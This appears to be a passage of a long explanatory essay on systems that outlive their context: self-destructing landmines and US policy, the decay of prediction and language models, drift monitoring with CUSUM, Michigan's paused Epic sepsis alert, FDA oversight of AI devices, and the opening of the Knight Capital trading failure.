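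The Pentagon argues that these mines give soldiers the military benefit without the lasting danger. Mines can slow a larger force or steer it to where defenders can concentrate their fire. Mercado argues that giving them up would risk American lives, and that the safeguards will prevent the mines from threatening civilians after a conflict. The Gulf War offers little support for the claimed military benefit. The services gave GAO no evidence that any of their mines had caused Iraqi casualties, destroyed equipment or restricted movement, although mines can deter an enemy without leaving such evidence.

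Human Rights Watch replies that, until it expires, a mine with a timer can't distinguish a civilian from a soldier any better than other mines can. The timer also adds a danger, because people walking through the minefield can't know when the mines will blow up. Aircraft and artillery can scatter thousands of mines in minutes with little precision, so the group thinks these mines could be more dangerous than hand-laid mines without timers.

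This last claim depends on how long the mines stay active. A thousand ordinary mines that remain live for 20 years would produce about 7.3 million mine-days of danger, where a mine-day is one mine live for one day. A thousand mines with working 15-day timers would produce at most 15,000. If 1% of the timers failed and those ten mines had no backup, they would add roughly another 73,000 over 20 years, far more than the whole minefield produced during its intended life. If their batteries died on day 120, they would add only about 1,000. An expiring minefield would therefore need to be much larger, or much closer to civilians, to do as much harm over its lifetime as an ordinary one. The size of the benefit also depends heavily on the backup.

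Expiry does much less to reduce the work of clearance, because timers reduce the number of objects to destroy but not the area to search. Deminers cannot tell a dead mine from a live one until they deal with it. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch told AFP that deminers have to approach any explosive object knowing that it may explode, and that self-deactivation is "not enough" (The Moscow Times, 2024).

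The two sides are therefore partly arguing about different numbers, and both numbers could be correct. The Pentagon's 6 in 1 million is the chance that a mine still works. A deminer, or a farmer deciding whether to plough, needs to know the chance that a field contains something explosive. Judging by the Army's own 2–5% figure, that chance is high for any large minefield.

### The December 2025 memo and what followed

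On 2 December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ended the Biden-era limits again. His memo (Department of War, 2025) orders a policy review within 90 days and sets rules that apply until he signs a new policy. These rules contain no geographic limits and let regional commanders approve the use of mines in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances.

Hegseth's rules on expiry are stricter than those in Amended Protocol II. Every mine must self-destruct within 30 days and have a backup, whether soldiers lay it by hand or scatter it, and whether it targets people or vehicles. The armed forces must also keep checking that these features still work in stored mines. The memo sets no maximum failure rate of its own. It describes mines with these features as posing no long-term hazard, but the evidence from Kuwait does not support a claim that strong.

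The checks on stored mines matter because the mines are old. Human Rights Watch reports that the United States last made antipersonnel mines in 1997 and that their batteries have a shelf life of 36 years. It expected the stock to become unusable by the early 2030s. A mine with a dead battery would probably fail to arm, which is the safer way to fail, but it would still be an explosive object that someone could find.

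Hegseth's rules also allow the armed forces to buy systems that soldiers can switch on remotely when a threat appears and switch off when it passes. Army officials had asked for something similar after the Gulf War. This kind of recall could follow a commander's needs more closely than a timer, but someone has to send the signal and it has to reach the mine, so recall makes sense only in addition to expiry.

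Amnesty International USA called the new policy "devastating" and said it would put more civilians at risk. The 90-day review period ended on 2 March 2026. By the end of that month, there were signs that US forces had used mines in the war with Iran. Four munitions experts cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran images appear to show land mines scattered by U.S. forces* (2026) said photographs from a village outside Shiraz showed BLU-91/B mines, the antitank type in the Gator system. The village is about three miles from a ballistic missile site, and the experts thought the mines might have been meant to obstruct mobile launchers. If US forces dropped them, it was their first known use of scatterable antitank mines since 1991.

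Iran's state news agency reported at least one death, and witnesses told a visiting journalist that a 31-year-old father had died. State television reported several deaths, according to CBS News, which could not verify the images. US Central Command declined to comment. A BLU-91/B mine responds to the magnetic signature of a large vehicle, but it can also explode when a person moves it. Iranian media reported that some had exploded after people handled them.

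These deaths happened during the war, when the mines may still have been serving their military purpose, so they are not a case of context-stale behaviour. They fit Human Rights Watch's objection that a timer does not protect civilians who come across a mine before the timer runs out. According to the Open Source Munitions Portal, a database of weapons images, the BLU-91/B has three self-destruct settings. Even on the longest, 15 days, any of these mines still on the ground in mid-April would have been a dud.

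On 3 April, a month after the review was due, Human Rights Watch was still asking Hegseth what US policy on mines was. Its letter, *US use of air-dropped landmine systems in Iran* (2026), also asked whether American forces had used Gators in Iran, when and where, and whether they had warned civilians. The protocol already requires armies to record most of this information, and to warn civilians unless circumstances do not permit it. People living near Shiraz would most need the timer settings, because without them they cannot know when the mines should have destroyed themselves.

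*US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying* (Sampson, 2026) reported that in July the Army was testing an autonomous version of the Volcano dispenser, which can spread up to 960 mines over 32 acres. If 2–5% of a full load failed to self-destruct, as expected from the Army's 1998 manual, 19 to 48 mines would remain, and deminers would have to search all 32 acres to find them.

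## Prediction models that get worse with age

A prediction model keeps producing forecasts for as long as someone supplies data in the expected format. It generally has nothing like the timer or battery that can end a self-destructing mine's working life, and its forecasts look the same after they stop being accurate.

### Error against age

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) measured how a model's errors changed with its age, defined as the time since its last training. They used 32 datasets from four industries: flight delays at 15 US airports, next-day prices of 11 stocks, waiting times at four outpatient facilities, and next-day temperature and humidity in Basel. On each dataset they tried a linear regression, a neural network, and two models that combine many decision trees (a random forest and a gradient-boosting model), for a total of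 128 model-dataset pairs.

They simulated 20,000 deployments. In each one, they picked a random date, trained a model on the year of data before it, and measured the model's mean squared error at that point. They then measured the error on data from a random later date and divided this error by the first. A ratio of 1 means the model is as accurate as when it was new, while a ratio of 2 means its squared error has doubled, which makes a typical miss about 40% larger. They plotted the ratio against the model's age.

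Vela and colleagues observed degradation in 91% of the model-dataset pairs. In some, the error rose steadily. Other models performed well for a year or more and then failed abruptly, with no particular change in the data at that point. In some pairs the typical error hardly changed but the spread widened, so individual forecasts became less dependable even though the average looked fine. Some errors also rose and fell over the year, even for hospital and airport data with no visible seasonal pattern.

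Two models can age differently on the same data. On one dataset, the neural network was accurate for a year and then began to fail, while the linear regression stayed accurate throughout. One likely reason is that model types extrapolate differently. A random forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it cannot forecast a stock price above the highest one in that data, whereas a linear model can follow a rising trend. Vela and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their examples of abrupt failure came from data with moderate, predictable growth.

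They conclude that ageing is different from drift in the data, and that the remedy lies in the models. This goes too far, because a trained model does not change by itself. If new data came from exactly the same distribution as the old, the model's expected error would be the same at any age. The experiment does show that the size of a change in the data poorly predicts how much the error will grow, which also depends on the model.

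The 91% figure describes test pairs, about 116 of 128, not models in use. Airports and stocks supplied 26 of the 32 datasets, so anything unusual about that data could strongly affect the result. The researchers left out data with abrupt changes, which probably lowered the figure, and kept only pairs with a good initial fit, which may have raised it. They also did not maintain the models, although many owners of deployed models do.

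The figure also does not measure harm, since a doubled error in a forecast of tomorrow's humidity may hurt nobody. The article gives no minimum size for a decline to count, and Vela and colleagues describe the errors in two of their "gradual" examples as virtually unchanged for several years.

### From collapse to almost no change

Later results vary widely. Many are reported as AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random case in which the event happened than to a random case in which it didn't. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

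In *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026), a classifier that predicts engagement with questions on the Stack Exchange forums scored about 0.76 at first, but within 52 weeks it fell below 0.45, which is worse than guessing. *Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center* reports that models predicting which callers will hang up scored 0.32 to 0.38 after the centre changed its staffing and consolidated its agents' skills. Adding operational measures to the inputs raised one of these models to 0.715 without newer training data. Part of what looked like concept drift was therefore a change that the centre could measure but the first models had no data on.

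The image models in *Drift Happens* learned to tell the sex of American high-school seniors from portraits taken between 1905 and 2013. The most accurate model scored about 93% on portraits from the period it was trained on and 79% on later ones, while the simplest fell only from 69% to 62%. Hairstyles and other details that distinguish the sexes well in one decade become less useful in another, so a model that relies on them loses more accuracy. The more accurate models still did better on average, but their advantage disappeared in the most distant years.

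Other models declined little with age. In the same study, most models that sorted scientific papers into subjects lost only about 3 points. That figure may understate the effect of age, because all of these models were built on language models that had already learned from a large body of text. For example, a classifier trained on papers up to 2005 was built on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 that had already learned some later vocabulary. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) examined forecasts of processor and memory use and found no general gradual decline across 16 series. Errors on some machines rose suddenly, and at least one rise reversed when the machine's workload came to resemble the training data again.

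Hospital models can also rank patients well for years. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* trained models on single years of Hong Kong data from 2008 to 2017 and tested each on patients from 2018. All scored above 0.85 at predicting deaths. The model trained on 2013 data did best, slightly better than the one trained on 2017 data.

### Good rankings, wrong totals

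AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A model that doubled every patient's estimated risk would keep the same AUROC while predicting twice as many deaths.

*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used 409,307 visits to a children's emergency department in Perth, Australia, to simulate five years of forecasting which children would need admission. Adding up the children's predicted probabilities of admission gives a forecast of the beds needed that day. Without retraining, AUROC slipped from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, but the average daily error in the bed forecast rose from 2.73 beds to 10.6. The hospital admitted about 38 children a day, so the old model's forecast was off by more than a quarter on average, and it was usually too low. Most of the change came after COVID-19 spread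 widely in Western Australia in early 2022.

The researchers also compared retraining schedules, averaging the results over the five years:

| Retraining | AUROC | Daily error in beds |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.57 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.73 |
| Every three months | 0.842 | 3.69 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.08 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.86 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 |

Retraining every three years instead of every week more than doubles the bed errors, but AUROC does not show this difference.

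*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, which draws on a Polish intensive-care registry covering 2010 to 2020, uses the term *level drift* when only the overall level of predicted risk is wrong. The model still ranked patients well but over-predicted deaths, and re-estimating the baseline risk can be enough to correct that. In *structural drift*, the weights on individual risk factors are wrong, and the owner has to refit the whole model.

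### Language models and their training dates

A language model's training text ends at a cutoff date. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that models did steadily worse on more recent medical guidelines, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. They wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that medical organisations had revised. Each question offered the current recommendation, the old one, two wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5, a leading model in 2025, chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15% of the time. Giving models search tools had effects ranging from a 3% loss to a 14% gain.

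Language models know less about recent changes even before their training cutoffs, probably because new knowledge appears in few documents at first. *LibEvoBench* (2026) supports this explanation with programming questions about software libraries, in which some functions change between versions and others stay the same. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had cutoffs later than every version tested, but they still did worse on the changed functions. The gap widened for newer versions, while scores on unchanged functions stayed flat. For models with cutoffs in the middle of the range, scores on changed functions fell by 4.8 points before the cutoff and by another 8.3 after it. A model's knowledge is therefore less current than its published cutoff date suggests.

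Reasoning seems to hold up better than recall. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, gave eight language models 1,643 multi-step questions based on mathematics and physics papers from a 26-month period. On average, the models scored 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after their cutoffs. But when three of the models had to fill in words blanked out of the papers' abstracts, they were 0.7 to 2.3 points less accurate on papers published after their cutoffs.

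Their results also make other declines harder to interpret. A model may do well on old questions because it has memorised the source text, in which case a drop after the cutoff partly reflects the loss of an unfair advantage. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) cites earlier research which found that newer language models are more capable but often decline faster on questions about later events, and memorisation could be one reason.

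### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

An owner can monitor a model at three points, starting with its inputs. The lender whose model predicts defaults from the type of job contract could check whether this month's applicants resemble those in the training data. A statistical test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. The lender can run this check on the day the applications arrive, because it doesn't require knowing who defaulted, and it also catches broken data feeds. But the test can miss a large difference when there are few applicants, and it will trigger an alarm over a trivial one when there are enough. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* confirmed on X-rays that detection depends heavily on sample size.

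The lender can also watch the model's outputs, such as the average forecast or the share of applicants it rates as risky. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, built a monitor of this kind using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The monitor compares a model's recent predictions of death within two weeks with its predictions for earlier patients. It detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, and those changes were associated with a fall of 0.12 in AUROC for patients with respiratory disease. The monitor detected no shift when two other hospitals upgraded a different blood test.

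A model's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, so monitoring either one cannot reveal pure concept drift, such as the year when more of the lender's permanent workers defaulted. Comparing forecasts with true outcomes is therefore the most direct check, but also the slowest. If it takes a year to learn whether a loan has defaulted, today's accuracy figure describes forecasts made a year ago. If permanent jobs become less secure in January, the figure looks normal until the following January, and by then the lender has approved a year's worth of loans using bad forecasts. Counting the defaults so far does not solve the problem, because new loans have had little time to default and always look healthy. A fairer early check compares loans at the same age, for example by counting defaults within three months of approval, though the numbers will be small.

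Some outcomes can never be observed. A lender cannot find out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and a hospital whose sepsis alert prompts treatment cannot know what would have happened without the treatment.

### A detector in full

Error rates fluctuate, so the owner needs a rule for deciding when a rise is real. One of the oldest is the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running total of how far errors exceed their normal level:

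S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − m − k), with an alarm when S_t ≥ h

Here x_t is the error rate in period t and m is the normal error rate. The allowance k is the excess the owner will ignore in any one period, and h is the total that triggers an alarm. The sum starts at zero and the max keeps it from going lower, so a run of good periods cannot hide a later rise in errors. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, recommends setting k to half the rise the owner wants to catch.

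Suppose a model normally gets 10% of cases wrong and its owner wants to catch a rise to 15%. The rise is 5 points, so k is 2.5 points, and the owner sets h at 10 points. While the error rate stays at 10%, each period contributes 10 − 10 − 2.5 = −2.5, and the sum remains at zero. Then the error rate rises to 15%:

| Period after the rise | Calculation | S_t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 15 − 10 − 2.5 | 2.5 |
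| 2 | 2.5 + 15 − 10 − 2.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 + 15 − 10 − 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 7.5 + 15 − 10 − 2.5 | 10, alarm |

The alarm comes in the fourth period. If each period is a month and outcomes take a year to arrive, that is about 16 months after the change began.

Raising h reduces false alarms but delays true ones. By how much depends on the noise. If the owner learns the outcomes of about 36 cases per period, chance alone moves a 10% error rate by about 5 points (one standard deviation). Tables from the software company SAS then give these averages:

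| Alarm threshold h | Periods between false alarms | Periods to detect a rise to 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 39 | 4.5 |
| 15 points | 118 | 6.4 |
| 20 points | 335 | 8.4 |
| 25 points | 931 | 10.4 |

These figures are approximate because they are calculated for normally distributed noise, and error counts from 36 cases are somewhat skewed. With weekly periods and a threshold of 10 points, a hospital that monitored 50 models that had not degraded would get more than one false alarm a week, and its staff might soon stop investigating alarms. At 25 points, it would get one false alarm about every four months, but detecting a degraded model would take more than twice as long.

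More data speeds up detection and makes false alarms rarer. Increasing the outcomes per period from 36 to 144 halves the noise. A threshold of 8.75 points would then detect the same rise in 4.3 periods on average, with one false alarm about every 5,300 periods.

CUSUM is good at detecting small, lasting changes. A simpler chart that raises an alarm only when a single period is three standard deviations from normal would take about 44 periods to detect the rise to 15%. But CUSUM is slow when the change is smaller than the one it was set up to detect. A rise to 12.5% adds nothing to the sum on average, so only chance fluctuations can push it over the threshold, which takes about 38 periods with h at 25 points.

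### What retraining can and cannot fix

The usual response to an alarm is to retrain the model on newer data, which often works well. Monthly retraining kept the Perth forecasts accurate, and each run would take about five minutes on four powerful processors. Quarterly retraining restored much of the forum classifier's accuracy. In Toronto, Subasri and colleagues got better results by updating when their monitor detected a shift than by updating at fixed intervals.

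Retraining does not always stop the decline. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested fraud detectors over four successive periods using F1, a score that combines the share of frauds a model catches with the share of its alerts that are correct. The model without retraining fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Retrained versions scored 6% to 10% higher, but they declined too. Fraud also became rarer, which makes a high F1 harder to achieve and may explain part of the fall. If the owner of such a model used a tool to detect rises in its error rate, and reset the tool's baseline after every retraining, each worse error rate would become the new baseline and the tool could miss the long decline.

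Retraining depends on the same late outcomes as monitoring. A lender that waits a year for defaults can only retrain on loans that are at least a year old. A longer history gives the model more examples but also more outdated ones. *Temporal Generalization* (Madaan, Chopra and Cho, 2025) tested whether owners could anticipate change by averaging past versions of a model or extrapolating the trend between them. No method consistently beat using the latest version.

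Frequent updating also has risks. A model may forget older patterns that later return, or learn from outcomes that its own forecasts influenced. Vela and colleagues note that hospitals and other high-risk users have often avoided automatic retraining for such reasons.

Even a successfully retrained model may no longer be predicting the right thing. Training looks for the function f that minimises the average of a loss L(f(X), Y), where X is the input, Y is the recorded outcome, and L determines how heavily each kind of error counts. Retraining repeats the search with newer examples of X and Y. People choose what to record as Y and how to define L, and retraining on new data does not change those choices.

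In the Perth study, Y was hospital admission and the purpose was to forecast demand for beds. Suppose the hospital began caring for some children at home, with nurses monitoring them remotely, but still recorded them as admissions. After a few rounds of retraining, the model would predict admissions as accurately as before, and managers who relied on it would keep beds empty for children who were at home. The CUSUM would stay near zero because it measures errors against the same recorded outcome.

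Automatic retraining could make this harder to notice, because it prevents the drop in accuracy that would give an owner reason to reconsider what an old model is for. Comparing the forecasts with the number of beds in use would expose the mistake, but someone would first have to suspect that admissions no longer matched bed use.

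## A hospital sepsis alert and the arrival of COVID-19

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital turned off alerts from a model that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient less than a month earlier. Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It is a leading cause of death in US hospitals, and early treatment can save lives.

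Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, meant as the percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours, according to Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Michigan set the alert to go off at a score of 6. Even if the scores are accurate, about 94 of every 100 patients who score exactly 6 will not develop sepsis in that time. The hospital had accepted many false alarms to catch some cases early.

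### Why the alerts multiplied

The score rises with signs such as fever and fast breathing. Before 2020, these signs often meant a bacterial infection, and staff could respond to an alert with tests and antibiotics. COVID-19 causes the same signs, but antibiotics don't work against viruses. The training data came from patients treated before the disease existed, so the model scored COVID-19 patients the same way as other patients with these signs.

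In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues call the alerts spurious. They write that the pandemic "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis", which is concept drift. They also blame changes in the patients' demographic characteristics, which would be covariate shift.

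COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis, so "spurious" is too strong a word for some of the alerts. In *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023) found sepsis caused by the virus in 28% of COVID-19 hospitalisations at five Massachusetts hospitals. In the first months of the pandemic, a third of those patients died, compared with about 15% of patients with presumed bacterial sepsis. Many alerts at Michigan were probably for patients in danger. The alerts were less useful than before because staff often already knew how ill these patients were, and because hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections.

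### Alerts at 24 hospitals

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked whether alerts had increased as much as Michigan's nurses reported. They collected scores from four health systems, based in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri, between November 2019 and April 2020. They counted at most one alert per patient per day, when the patient's score reached 6, and aligned the data by the week of each hospital's first COVID-19 case. The table gives daily figures for all 24 hospitals combined.

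| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%.

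The share of patients with alerts rose partly because hospitals cancelled planned operations, which removed many of their healthier patients. But cancellations cannot increase the number of alerts. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would be 14%. Cancellations therefore explain at most 5 percentage points of the 11-point rise. The rest came from patients who scored higher than the hospitals' usual patients, as people with severe COVID-19 would.

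Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their figures do not show that a smaller share of alerts was correct. They are more cautious than the earlier letter and note that even accurate alerts can disrupt a hospital that is short of staff. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote both papers, chaired the committee that switched the alerts off, so the main accounts of the decision come partly from someone who helped make it.

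### What too many alerts cost

Even a correct alert takes time, because someone has to stop and assess the patient. The rise in the study works out to about 17 extra alerts per hospital per day, or nearly three hours of work if each took ten minutes. That is manageable for a whole hospital, but the alerts would have been concentrated on the wards with the sickest patients, where nurses had the least time. Singh told Piatek that nurses at Michigan reported a level of alerts that "felt untenable".

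Staff who receive too many alerts may also stop responding to them, including the correct ones, a problem known as *alert fatigue*. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this as much to fatigue and workload as to the model's errors.

Switching alerts off can also lead to deaths. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024), which pooled 18 studies, found that the risk of death was 19% lower where emergency departments used sepsis alerts. This is an association across many different systems, so it gives little idea of what harm the pause did at Michigan. The 24-hospital study did not measure alert fatigue or harm to patients either, so the case for the pause rests on the nurses' reports and the number of alerts.

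### A weak model before the pandemic

The model also performed poorly before the pandemic. A University of Michigan team tested it on hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019, according to Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*. Testing a model on patients its developer had no part in choosing is called *external validation*. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) reports that across 38,455 hospitalisations, the model had an AUROC of 0.63 and issued alerts for only 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

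*From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) also reports that the model sent alerts during 18% of hospitalisations. That is about 180 of every 1,000 hospitalisations, of which 22 involved sepsis and 158 did not. Another 44 involved sepsis but had no alert.

These results come from the ordinary conditions for which hospitals had bought the model, so staleness cannot explain them. One likely cause is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the model's alerts partly reflected what doctors had worked out.

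If 12% of alerts were correct before the pandemic, as in the validation, and all the extra alerts in spring 2020 were false, the share of correct alerts would have fallen to about 8%. That would be a real decline, but most alerts were already false before the pandemic.

Nurses noticed that there were too many alerts, but they could not easily tell that the model was missing two-thirds of sepsis cases, because a missed case produces no alert and each nurse cares for only a few patients at a time. If the pandemic had lowered the scores instead of raising them, the model would have sent fewer alerts and nurses would have had much less reason to complain.

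### Who could switch it off

The nurses' reports led to action because Michigan already had a committee responsible for the AI tools used in patient care. The committee had the authority and the means to stop the alerts, which made it the model's owner in practice, although Epic had built the model. It acted between three and four weeks after the first COVID-19 patient arrived, around when alerts across the 24 hospitals were rising fastest. Without such a committee, someone would have had to decide during an emergency who could turn off a safety tool.

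Finlayson and colleagues recommend that every hospital using such tools set up a similar committee. It should make concerns easy to report, tell the people who report them what happened next, and watch for changes that may affect a model, such as new scanners, updated record software, or a merger that brings in different patients. Some changes are much harder to notice than a pandemic. For example, changes in how insurers pay for sepsis have raised the number of diagnoses that hospitals record.

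This advice is sensible, but there is little evidence that committees work. Many of the 24 hospitals had a similar rise in alerts, and Wong and colleagues mention a pause only at Michigan. They did not compare hospitals with and without committees.

A hospital also has to decide who can turn a tool back on. Marcus Schabacker, head of the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, told a conference in November 2026 that hospitals should settle who has authority over an AI tool before they introduce it. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) lists three decisions to assign: overriding the tool in the moment, suspending it across a unit, and judging whether it is safe to use again.

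### The model after the pause

Finlayson and colleagues write that the committee decided to "decommission" the model, but the alerts later came back. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that Michigan was using the original version for live alerts until it moved to version 2. Their data for version 2 begin in November 2024.

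Epic had released version 2 in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems, including Michigan's. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Michigan had the lowest figure, so about seven of every eight patients flagged there were still flagged in error.

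The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore get far too many alerts or miss many patients. Unless the hospital silenced repeat alerts, staff would also receive 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

Version 2 is clearly better, but the data come from the period immediately after each hospital introduced it, so they don't show how its performance changes over time. By August 2025, 731 hospitals belonging to 95 organisations used version 2, while more than 100 organisations were still using the original, three years after Epic released a replacement.

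### US rules on AI that changes after release

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software, and has authorised more than 1,600 devices that use AI. It has traditionally focused on checking devices before release, but an AI device can become less safe after release if its manufacturer changes it or if the hospital around it changes.

The FDA accepts a *predetermined change control plan* for changes to a device. It has issued guidance on these plans for AI devices, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes in *How to Measure Performance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The manufacturer describes in advance which changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A plan for a sepsis model might allow yearly retraining, provided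 the new version passes a specified accuracy test.

Such a plan makes it quicker to update a model once someone knows it is out of date. It does not detect that the patients have changed, and a plan written in 2019 is unlikely to have covered COVID-19.

The FDA addressed that gap in draft guidance in January 2025. It warned that the performance of AI devices "may change or degrade over time" and advised manufacturers to plan how to monitor it, according to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. In October 2026 the guidance was still a draft, though the FDA had made finalising it a top priority for the following 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even final guidance is generally not binding on manufacturers.

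The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), open until 1 December that year, asked how hospitals, manufacturers and others measure the performance of AI devices in use. The agency acknowledged that developers mostly test devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. It asked what prompts a closer evaluation and how organisations respond when performance falls, but not who should have the power to switch a device off. It also treated "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" as synonyms, which could lead a manufacturer to monitor only a model's inputs and miss pure concept drift.

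The request proposed no new policy, and the work since then is still mostly preparation. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Its ideas include regular benchmark tests and having clinicians review samples of a device's output, according to Goryachev (2026). RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the discussion paper drew more than 500 comments.

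The FDA has also hired ECRI to track how AI devices perform in hospitals, as ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December. Yesil (2026) writes in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that the project will analyse 12 months of data and publish the results on public dashboards. ECRI will be recruiting hospitals until March 2027, so the results will not be available soon. The project could reveal that a device is failing at many hospitals at once, which no single hospital's committee can see, but each hospital would still have to decide how to respond.

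### Tools outside the rules

Many hospital tools are not legally medical devices. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions. *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), Innolitics' transcript of the agency's current guidance, lists them. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with medical information, such as test results or treatment guidelines, and offer recommendations to a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently rather than rely primarily on the software.

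FDA oversight also depends on how soon the predicted event would happen. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a tool that estimates a patient's future risk of heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same tool predicts a heart problem within 24 hours, it remains under FDA oversight. CITI Program, a training provider, lists sepsis alerts among the time-critical alarms that the guidance treats as devices. But the law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA has not defined "time-critical".

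The FDA has not always reviewed software that in principle counts as a medical device. Hospitals put Epic's original sepsis model into use without an FDA review, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*, and no formal system monitored its performance across hospitals.

The exemption relies on professionals to catch bad recommendations. A doctor who can see the reasons for a recommendation may well notice that it makes no sense for a particular patient. But a model can become less accurate while each recommendation still looks reasonable, and detecting the decline requires records from many patients. The FDA's device rules do not require anyone to collect those records for exempt tools, so monitoring depends largely on the hospital and the vendor.

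## Knight Capital and the trading code nobody removed

On 1 August 2012, a trading function that the American stockbroker Knight Capital had abandoned nine years earlier started up again. Over 45 minutes, it made share trades that lost Knight more than $460 million. Staff had minutes to decide whether to switch it off, while the University of Michigan's hospital had weeks to make the same decision about its sepsis alerts.

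The fullest public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

### A function without its counter

Knight used a program called SMARS to send orders to stock exchanges. SMARS received a *parent order*, for example to buy 1,000 shares, and split it into smaller *child orders*. Power Peg was an old function inside SMARS. As its child orders were filled, a counter added up the shares traded, and Power Peg stopped when the total reached the size of the parent order.

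Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its live trading servers. In 2005, its programmers wanted the counter for another application and moved it to an earlier point in the SMARS code. They did not test Power Peg afterwards, so they did not discover that it no longer received the count.

Suppose Power Peg was filling an order for 1,000 shares in lots of 100. Before 2005, it would have stopped after ten trades, but after 2005 it would have kept trading until someone shut it down. This did no harm for seven years because nothing activated the function.

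### One server of eight

In August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was due to open a trading programme for small investors' orders. Knight wrote new SMARS code so that its customers could take part, and planned to replace Power Peg with it. The programmers marked orders for the programme by reusing a yes-or-no flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Once the old code was removed, setting the flag to "yes" would only mark an order for the programme.

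Knight began installing the new code in stages on 27 July. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight SMARS servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. As a result, "yes" now started the new code on seven servers but still started Power Peg on the eighth.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, pre-market orders caused an internal system to send staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". These e-mails were a warning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Even if they had, the wording might not have alarmed them, since an obsolete function ought to be disabled.

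### Forty-five minutes

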